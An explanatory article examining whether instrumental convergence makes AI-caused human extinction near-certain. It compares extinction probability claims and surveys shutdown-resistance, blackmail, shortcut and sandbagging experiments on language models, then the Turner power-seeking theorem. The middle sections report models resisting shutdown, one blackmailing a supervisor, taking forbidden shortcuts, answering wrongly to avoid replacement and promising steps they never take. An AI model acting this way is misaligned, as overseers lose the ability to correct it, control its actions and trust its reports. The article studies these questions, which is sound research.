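# Does instrumental convergence make human extinction from AI nearly certain? Time spans and probabilities

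## The argument and the claims of near-certain extinction

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving a very wide range of ultimate goals. Philosophers and computer scientists who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the claim to predict how a powerful AI would behave even when nobody knows its ultimate goals. Some of them conclude that such a system would almost certainly kill everyone. Others accept much of the reasoning but think extinction is far less likely.

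Part of that gap is real disagreement, and part comes from people attaching percentages to different things. One person's figure is for the death of all humans, while another's is for the loss of human control. Some people give a probability that applies only if someone builds a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task), while others leave open whether that happens. The periods range from two decades to a few thousand years, and some claims have no date.

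### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone saving for a trip to Japan wants the money instrumentally. The same money would be just as useful for buying a piano, so this is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

In this literature, an AI "wants" a result if it keeps acting to bring that result about, whether or not it has feelings. One example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan when it meets an obstacle but keeps working toward checkmate. The example comes from *The Problem*, a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

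In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the talk that went with the paper, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it. If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop working towards the old one, so it has reason to protect its current goal. It also has reason to improve itself, because better algorithms would help in every later game. Finally, it has reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal, and a goal that is only about chess gives no weight to whoever held them before. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08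 Talk*, said the robot would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess.

Omohundro also argued that an AI would come to pursue its goals consistently. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by their own standards. He expected that a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would remove flaws of this kind until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, which scores outcomes on a single scale of preference and maximizes the expected score.

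The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the pioneering work and restated the idea as a thesis. There are several instrumental goals, he held, whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five:

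- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom attached more conditions to this list than people who cite it usually mention. His argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular machine, as long as something else continues to pursue the same goal. He also saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but the agent loses little by keeping those beliefs if it expects to meet no such bookmaker or refuses to bet. An agent may also find further resources not worth the effort if it has no easy way to get them or if equally powerful rivals oppose it.

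However, he thought that even a modest goal could have large consequences. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them so that it can recount them repeatedly, provided that no other action would serve its goals better and the recounting doesn't set those goals back.

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might therefore be to calculate the digits of pi.

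Together the two theses make harmless-sounding goals look dangerous. Bostrom wrote that in many situations the pi-calculator would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself. Humans might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he went further and described existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. But the passage is hedged, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. Bostrom says only that the outlines of an argument for fearing this outcome begin to appear. Gallow also distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates, that something would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is still unlikely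 to try to become one.

### The argument, step by step

No single text is the official version of the argument for near-certain extinction. Its parts, in the order in which most writers need them, are these:

1. Developers build AI agents powerful enough to take control of the world from humanity.
2. Some of these agents are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their makers did not intend and would not want.
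3. The misaligned agents seek power and resources on a scale that brings them into conflict with humanity.
4. They win.
5. All humans die as a result.
6. Each of the five steps above is almost certain, given the ones before it.

Therefore human extinction from AI is almost certain.

Instrumental convergence mainly supports step 3. It is supposed to let someone predict that an AI will seek power while knowing only that its goals are wrong, not what they are. Its proponents use it again at step 5, where the same need for resources and security gives the AI a reason to take what humans live on, or to remove them as rivals. It also lends some indirect support to step 4, since an agent that improves its own reasoning and technology becomes harder to beat.

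Instrumental convergence has no bearing on whether developers will build such systems, and it does not show that the systems will be misaligned. The orthogonality thesis does not show that either, because it holds only that a very intelligent system could have bad goals, while step 2 is the claim that these systems will have them. Writers defend step 2 by pointing to how companies train AI. MIRI, for instance, argues that present training shapes a system's outward behaviour without reliably determining the goals behind it.

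Step 6 turns a warning into a forecast of near-certain extinction, and many people who defend the other five steps do not accept it. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out much the same case as four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. They advise readers to treat arguments of this kind as trying to show that a conclusion is plausible, not that it is very probable or proven.

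Step 6 depends on each of the first five steps being nearly certain. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 95% each it is 77%, and at 99% each it is 95%. To get 99% from this argument alone, the steps must average about 99.8%. These products are a minimum for the total risk from AI, because AI could also cause extinction in other ways. For example, terrorists might deliberately set an AI to kill everyone, with no misalignment involved.

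### Four outcomes that go by the name of doom

People in this debate often give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause an extreme disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes. Extinction is the complete elimination of human life. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom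 in their personal lives. The philosophers count only the first three as humanity failing to survive.

Another common term, disempowerment, overlaps with these four. It means humanity's permanent loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is one form of disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than disempowerment and may be much less probable. The first four steps of the argument lead only to disempowerment. Some philosophical versions of the argument stop there, concluding that AI will have disempowered humanity by 2100.

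### Event, condition and forecast period

A probability of disaster has a definite meaning only when the event, the condition the speaker is assuming, and the forecast period (the span of time the claim covers) are clear. If one is missing, two figures from the same person can seem to conflict. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and elsewhere as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. He may have changed his mind between the two remarks, but the figures could also be consistent, because the second has no time limit and "existential threat" can cover more than extinction.

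Whether the estimate assumes that someone builds a superintelligence matters as much. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds one this century, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if they do, their probability of extinction by this route is 54%. They could honestly answer "how likely is it that AI kills us all?" with either 90% or 54%, and a headline could use either figure.

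The best-known recent claim of near-certainty is conditional in this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in full in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They deliberately predict the outcome but not when it will happen. They do say that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", but they also call for an international treaty to stop it, which would make no sense if they thought it was bound to be built. A reader could fully accept their conditional claim and still think that humanity will probably survive, because it will not build superintelligence, or will learn much more before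 it does.

MIRI's research leadership attaches a different condition to its estimate, putting the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Yudkowsky has also given a figure with no stated condition. Kraus reports that he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure is the probability of one man's death rather than of human extinction, and the period it covers can only be the rest of his life.

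Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is usually cited for the claim that extinction is nearly certain within a set period. Business Insider reported that in a podcast interview he put the chance of extinction at 99.9% within a hundred years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, however, Fridman asks how likely it is that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy asks about the timeframe, Fridman says "a hundred years", and Yampolskiy answers that keeping such a system safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. The number, "99.99 and many more nines", comes from Fridman's introduction, which gives no timeframe.

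The clearest confirmation is in a later interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*. When the host suggested a 99.99% chance of an extinction-level event within the next hundred years, Yampolskiy replied, "Keep adding nines." Asked why he did not say 100%, he said that his arguments might contain a mistake and that there is a tiny chance humanity will decide to build only narrower tools. His figure therefore allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

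It is harder to tell which event Yampolskiy is predicting. He told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome from superintelligence, and his list of bad ones included mass suffering, lives without meaning, and humans kept safe but powerless, like animals in a zoo. People are still alive in all three. His comparison with perpetual motion is about whether humans can stay in control, and a further argument is needed to get from losing control to extinction.

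Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that self-sufficient machines would lead to human extinction over centuries, through a gradual displacement that does not require any AI to plot to seize power. Cappelen and his co-authors use the longest definite period, a few thousand years.

| Claim | Event | Condition | Forecast period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as Kraus quotes them | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding | None | No number; "will die" |
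| MIRI | Extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term | None | Above 90% |
| Yampolskiy, on Digital Disruption | Extinction-level event | None | 100 years | 99.99% or more |
| Landry and Ellen | Extinction | Self-sufficient machines exist | Centuries | Near-certain |
| Versions of the argument dated to 2100 | Permanent disempowerment, including extinction | None | To 2100 | At least the product of the premises |
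| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | None | A few thousand years | 0.01% to 66%, depending on assumptions |

The last row is surprising. Cappelen and his colleagues count more outcomes as disaster and allow more time, both of which can only raise the probability, yet their highest figure is still well below Yampolskiy's.

They calculate their figures from four ways humanity might escape. The science might prove too hard, governments might ban the research, the AI systems might have goals that leave humans alone, or humans might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each calculated assuming that the earlier escapes have failed. Their pessimist gives each escape a 10% chance, so the probability of disaster is 0.9⁴, or about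 66%. With an even-handed 50% chance for each, it is about 6%. Their strong optimist gives each a 90% chance and gets one in ten thousand, but they reject this optimism as unreasonable given the difficulties facing every escape.

For the same model to give 99.9%, each of the four escapes would need a chance of about one in 4,000. A longer time span cannot explain Yampolskiy's higher estimate, since his covers a hundred years and theirs covers thousands. He has to think that each escape is almost certain to fail and that extinction will come within a hundred years.

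## Whether AI systems would pursue useful means at any cost

Step 3 is the claim that misaligned agents will seek power on a scale that brings them into conflict with humanity. Most of its critics accept that power is useful for almost any goal, but deny that an agent will therefore take as much as it can get, whatever happens to everyone else.

### Three claims, each stronger than the last

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

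- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

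Thorstad's example is money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, so the first claim is true of him. He also pursues it, at least in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him each month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people try to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks that is partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't find world domination appealing.

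Gallow had already distinguished the first two claims. Thorstad added the third, and only that claim takes the argument as far as disempowerment. Reaching it from the first claim takes two inferences. The first inference moves from individual goals to agents, which usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The inference from the second claim to the third is a matter of degree.

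In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc makes a parallel objection to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose four escape routes appeared in the previous section. Even if some AI systems do seek power, he argues, the convergence thesis doesn't establish how much they will seek or how they will weigh it against their other values. A father needs some power and resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger premise, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. The premise is that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

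Both examples show that the inference is invalid as it stands. They are much weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because Thorstad and the father hold back for reasons that an AI might not share. Thorstad has scruples, and the father has limited time and no realistic way to become much more powerful. Someone who expects doom will reply that a misaligned superintelligence would have no scruples and few such limits. That may be right, but it assumes something about the AI's values and abilities, and instrumental convergence was supposed to let us predict an AI's behavior without knowing its values.

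Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many of an AI's possible final goals. For instance, an AI that wanted to entertain people would lose its audience. He argues that anyone who predicts that agents will risk catastrophe anyway must assume either that the agents place no value on human welfare and preferences or that their other goals can often outweigh the catastrophe.

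An AI might also lack the single-mindedness that the third claim requires. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a perfect maximizer, an agent that always does whatever scores best on one fixed scale, tends to acquire an interest in controlling everything. But perfect maximization would take more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent falls short of it. She imagines a range of systems that all keep a room at 68 degrees. The range starts with an ordinary thermostat, continues with one that also works the windows, and ends with a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire for the sake of the room. A system can be useful well before that point, and she thinks customers would have reason to prefer such a system, because one near the far end is hard to use without side effects.

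Grace wrote before companies widely sold language models as agents. In one future she described, most buyers wanted systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to achieve anything. Instead, organizations now let AI agents schedule work, update customer records and edit files. But her point about degree still holds, since a system can reliably work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it.

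### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin denies an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring vast resources helps with almost any goal. Philosophers generally agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom's conclusion depends on the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. Sharadin says we can't judge that premise without an account of what "promotes" means.

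The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this needs a baseline for comparison. One possible baseline is the agent doing nothing. Sharadin's counterexample is a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Another possible baseline is the agent not taking the action in question. Suppose that an email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and that the applicant will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees him the job, but by this test it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

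Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G when

P(G | A) > P(G | B),

that is, when the goal is more likely given A than given B. This handles the job applicant, but it splits Bostrom's premise into many different claims, one for each alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none at all does promote almost any goal. That isn't alarming, because an AI will rarely face only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it is simply false that this promotes almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars makes him no more likely to get it than one dollar does.

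He gets a similar result from the main rival account, which says that an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world is no closer to matching that goal, however much the agent owns, until it has counted some of the grains.

The gum example is less decisive than it looks. Bostrom's machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources because it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly. An agent that cares only about the probability of success would value even a gain of one in a billion. Sharadin answers this when he discusses open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi. He argues that vast resources might be useful to have, but trying to get them is difficult and can fail in ways that leave the agent much worse off than a modest plan would. For example,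 he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

Sharadin's objection is strongest for weak AI systems and weakest for the overwhelming superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. An AI that humans could catch and switch off has a lot to lose by trying to seize a continent's power supply, while one that could seize it with almost no risk has much less reason to settle for a moderate share. Even a superintelligence would have reason to take more only if the extra resources helped with its goal and it valued nothing else enough to hold back.

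### How an AI could come to give human survival almost no weight

Defenders of the third claim therefore need a reason to expect such AIs. Thorstad calls the usual reason the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue some things to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad replies that "misaligned" has to mean something different in the two halves of this argument. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone, and it wouldn't be surprising if companies deployed systems with flaws that small. For the second half to be plausible, the AI must either care far too little about human disempowerment or care so much about something else that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss. He calls the first catastrophic underweighting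 and the second rapid swamping.

One of the two main accounts of how training could produce goals that bad is that developers reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Milder cases have already happened. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

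The other is that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are right. One agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value collecting the keys. In a place with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Developers might miss such a flaw in a more advanced system, partly because these systems are hard to interpret and partly because a system with bad goals could have reason to hide them.

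Thorstad accepts that some errors of both kinds will happen and go unnoticed, but he doubts that they will be nearly large enough. A goal could go badly wrong if someone had to write it out as a short instruction, but language models learn from an enormous range of human writing and have a good grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

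This exchange shows that the model understands why the plan is monstrous, but not how much weight it would give that understanding if it could carry out the plan. MIRI complained that current training doesn't reliably determine the goals behind a system's behaviour, and a system could understand human morality very well without sharing it. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that no known case of goal misgeneralisation is nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require. Svarc says the same of the examples that Cappelen and his co-authors cite. In one, a language model had learned to ask the user at least one question before doing a sum, even when it already had all the numbers. The researchers who collected these cases had deliberately constructed many of them, and warned that the cases give little information about how often the problem would arise in practice.

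Grace adds that nobody knows how close an AI's values must be to human values to be safe. People's values differ too, and most of those differences aren't catastrophic. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and a system that learned human values from many examples might be similarly unlikely to miss a large part of them. But she allows that if training produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything.

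Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Svarc's general point that power-seeking need not go as far as destroying humanity, but reply that the motive also depends on how humans treat AI systems. If people constantly destroyed these systems and replaced them with better ones, took the products of their labour, and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for self-preservation or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe than under friendlier conditions. This route doesn't require the AI to be indifferent to people from the start, but it does add conditions. Cappelen and his co-authors say that the AI has to seek power and self-preservation, humans have to treat it very badly, and the combination has to lead to a catastrophe.

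They don't claim that these three things are likely to happen together. Instrumental convergence is only one of their reasons for thinking it will be hard to align AI systems, that is, to give them goals that leave humanity alone. They write that it is enough for their purposes if instrumental convergence "shaves a few percentage points off the probability of alignment".

That is a reasonable defence of their position, but it adds very little support to the view that extinction is nearly certain. In their four-escape model, taking five points off the chance of alignment raises the even-handed estimate of disaster from about 6.3% to 6.9%, and the pessimist's from 66% to 69%. Even if instrumental convergence reduced the chance of alignment to zero, the pessimist's estimate would rise only to 73%. If it also reduced the chance of successful oversight to zero, because the systems resisted every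 attempt to disable them, the estimate would be 81%. The remaining 19% is the chance that humanity never builds such systems, which instrumental convergence does not reduce.

Yudkowsky and Soares can leave out that 19%, since their claim assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. They also have a separate reason to expect misalignment, based on how training works. They then need instrumental convergence only to explain why an AI that puts almost no weight on human survival would take what humans need. Thorstad's bank robbery example is no objection to that, because such an AI would have no competing values of the relevant kind. But the near-certainty then depends on the claim that training will almost always produce an AI like this, and examples like the tomatoes and the keys fall far short of establishing it.

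### Experiments on shutdown

Experiments on current language models mostly test Thorstad's second claim, which concerns whether agents pursue convergent means at all. They can also give some idea of what the models will sacrifice to do so.

In a well-known 2025 experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message saying that fetching the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the published version of the study covered thirteen models, and that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

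Resistance fell sharply when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. It dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other, its resistance fell to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from 2025, attributes the resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions rather than a will to survive. The user had asked the models to finish the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without making clear which mattered more. The team ran a similar test on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter standard that counted any delay as a failure to comply. Without any instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it in advance to comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they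 made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply, it was 100%.

They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which ought to trigger a survival instinct if it has one. It still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when the team gave them the same clarified instructions. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers, too.

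These results count strongly against the idea that the models valued survival for its own sake, but instrumental convergence never implied that they would. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot. A reader objected under Google DeepMind's post that the models may well recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them, but care more about following explicit instructions. The reader also doubted that developers could keep writing new instructions for every harmful shortcut, and expected longer and more ambitious training tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is much narrower than a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve oneself. He thought such a tendency possible, but no longer saw this experiment as evidence for it.

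On either reading, a clear instruction from the user was enough to make almost all the models comply. That fits the second of Thorstad's claims and is evidence against applying the third to these models, since an agent that would do anything to stay running wouldn't stop because someone asked it to. The result is weaker evidence about future systems, which might give instructions less weight.

### Rule-breaking in ordinary work

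In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models in fictional crises. In one, Claude could infer from emails that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such work, rates the evidence on self-preservation from this and one other study as consistently but weakly positive. The scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model might have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Neither study covered slower strategies, such as acquiring resources or hiding abilities, which matter more to the argument for extinction.

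*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven deliberately undramatic, office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was short. The models could complete each task by following an official procedure or by taking a shortcut, which usually broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of these cases, with rates of about 17% each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

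The researchers also varied the tasks to see what made models more likely to take the shortcut. Telling a model that success was critical had no effect, and neither did adding a threat to its existence. Blocking the official route, so that the model could finish the task only by breaking the rules, made the largest difference. It raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the shortcut was permitted, models took it less often if it was useless than if it was useful.

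So a shortcut's usefulness matters, as the convergence thesis predicts. But even when breaking the rules was the only way to succeed, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that it couldn't cover the budget shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of models planning strategically against their users.

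AI systems sometimes become much more determined when they cannot reach a goal in the intended way. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and its attempts went far enough outside the test to set off a security alert, though they did no damage and leaked no information. The model had only a test score to gain, so this is a small real example of an AI pursuing a modest goal well beyond what anybody intended.

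### How much the rates vary

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, found much more self-preservation. It tested fifteen models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, train its replacement or report its own mistake. The agents resisted the outcome the person needed, at least mildly, in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of the episodes where they resisted, that outcome never happened.

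Rates for individual models varied widely around the average. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 was at 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same developer, had one of the lowest rates. These newer figures don't fit the pattern that Schlatter and his colleagues found, in which the most capable models they tested showed the most resistance and the problem might therefore grow with ability.

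Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. In 43% of its cases of self-preservation, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues score that as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though they grant that it can be reasonable. Handing a decision back is also nearly the opposite of seizing power. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more worryingly, acting covertly in 55% of its cases and intervening directly to prevent the outcome in 46%. But it took forbidden or otherwise suspect shortcuts in only 16.7% of runs in *Instrumental Choices*. Such rates apply to the situations tested and can change a great deal in others.

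Unlike Wiedermann-Möller and his colleagues, Zhang's team found that the agent's behavior depended on the threat it faced. It blocked the needed outcome in 24% of episodes when threatened with permanent deletion, but in 12% when threatened with restriction. Agents resisted most, in 69% of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power, which are resources and so fall under an item on Bostrom's list. Resistance to shutdown requests ranked near the middle.

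To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers compared scenarios that differed only in what would be lost. In a knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to their own replacement and deletion, and in 5% if the score had no such consequence, which looks like self-preservation. But when a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% if the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a budget cut slightly more often when it would remove an ordinary tool than when it would remove the agent itself.

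Some of this behaviour comes from the other values that Thorstad and Svarc say the argument leaves out. An agent that disobeys to save a clinic's records isn't indifferent to people. But a powerful system that disobeyed its users for what it took to be their own good could also end up in control of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that in episodes with self-preservation, what the agent said matched what it did only 43% of the time. Often it promised to take the required step and never took it. This bears on Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because it suggests that a model's assurance that it would not harm anyone is poor evidence of what it would do.

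None of these experiments gave a model an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The developers do estimate that risk for their own products. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic was judging its own current models, so its estimate can't settle what a superintelligence would do.

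### Models that suspect a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which could skew the results in either direction. Zhang and colleagues report that in the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, tests will make them look safer than they are.

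In the shutdown experiment, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89% of the runs in which the model had been instructed in advance to comply with shutdown but did not. A model may resist shutdown in a test but comply in ordinary use if it treats the test's shutdown warning as an obstacle it is meant to get around.

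Realistic tasks appear to make models less likely to suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, though a model could suspect a test without writing it down. In *SurvAIval*, two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

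## What mathematical results on power-seeking show

Experiments can only show what particular models do in particular tests, but some researchers have tried to prove general results about any highly capable agent whose goal is unknown. Most of these proofs build on a model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Turner and his colleagues wanted to know whether the worry about power-seeking machines has a mathematical basis or comes only from imagining machines as people.

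### The theorem

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the usual way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it. The world can be in any of a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Turner and colleagues assume that it does this perfectly, by following an "optimal policy".

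They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it as an average. Pick a state, draw a reward function at random, and work out how much reward a perfect agent could collect from there. Then average the answer over all the reward functions that might have come up. In symbols,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

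If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The theorem compares actions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the futures open to it on the right include a copy of those on the left, plus some extra ones. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes right better. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. But a reward function that gives its highest reward to one of the extra futures can favour right both before and after the swap.

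Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the relabelled versions of a reward function, meaning all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Right always gets at least as many votes as the alternative, and for some reward functions it gets more. This is what they mean by calling an action optimal for "most" reward functions.

A broader theorem covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. Under most relabellings, such an agent will avoid ending up in any one particular state if there are at least two others in which it could stay. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most relabellings make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. Staying alive is therefore usually optimal, even though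 most of the reward functions are unrelated to the game's normal score.

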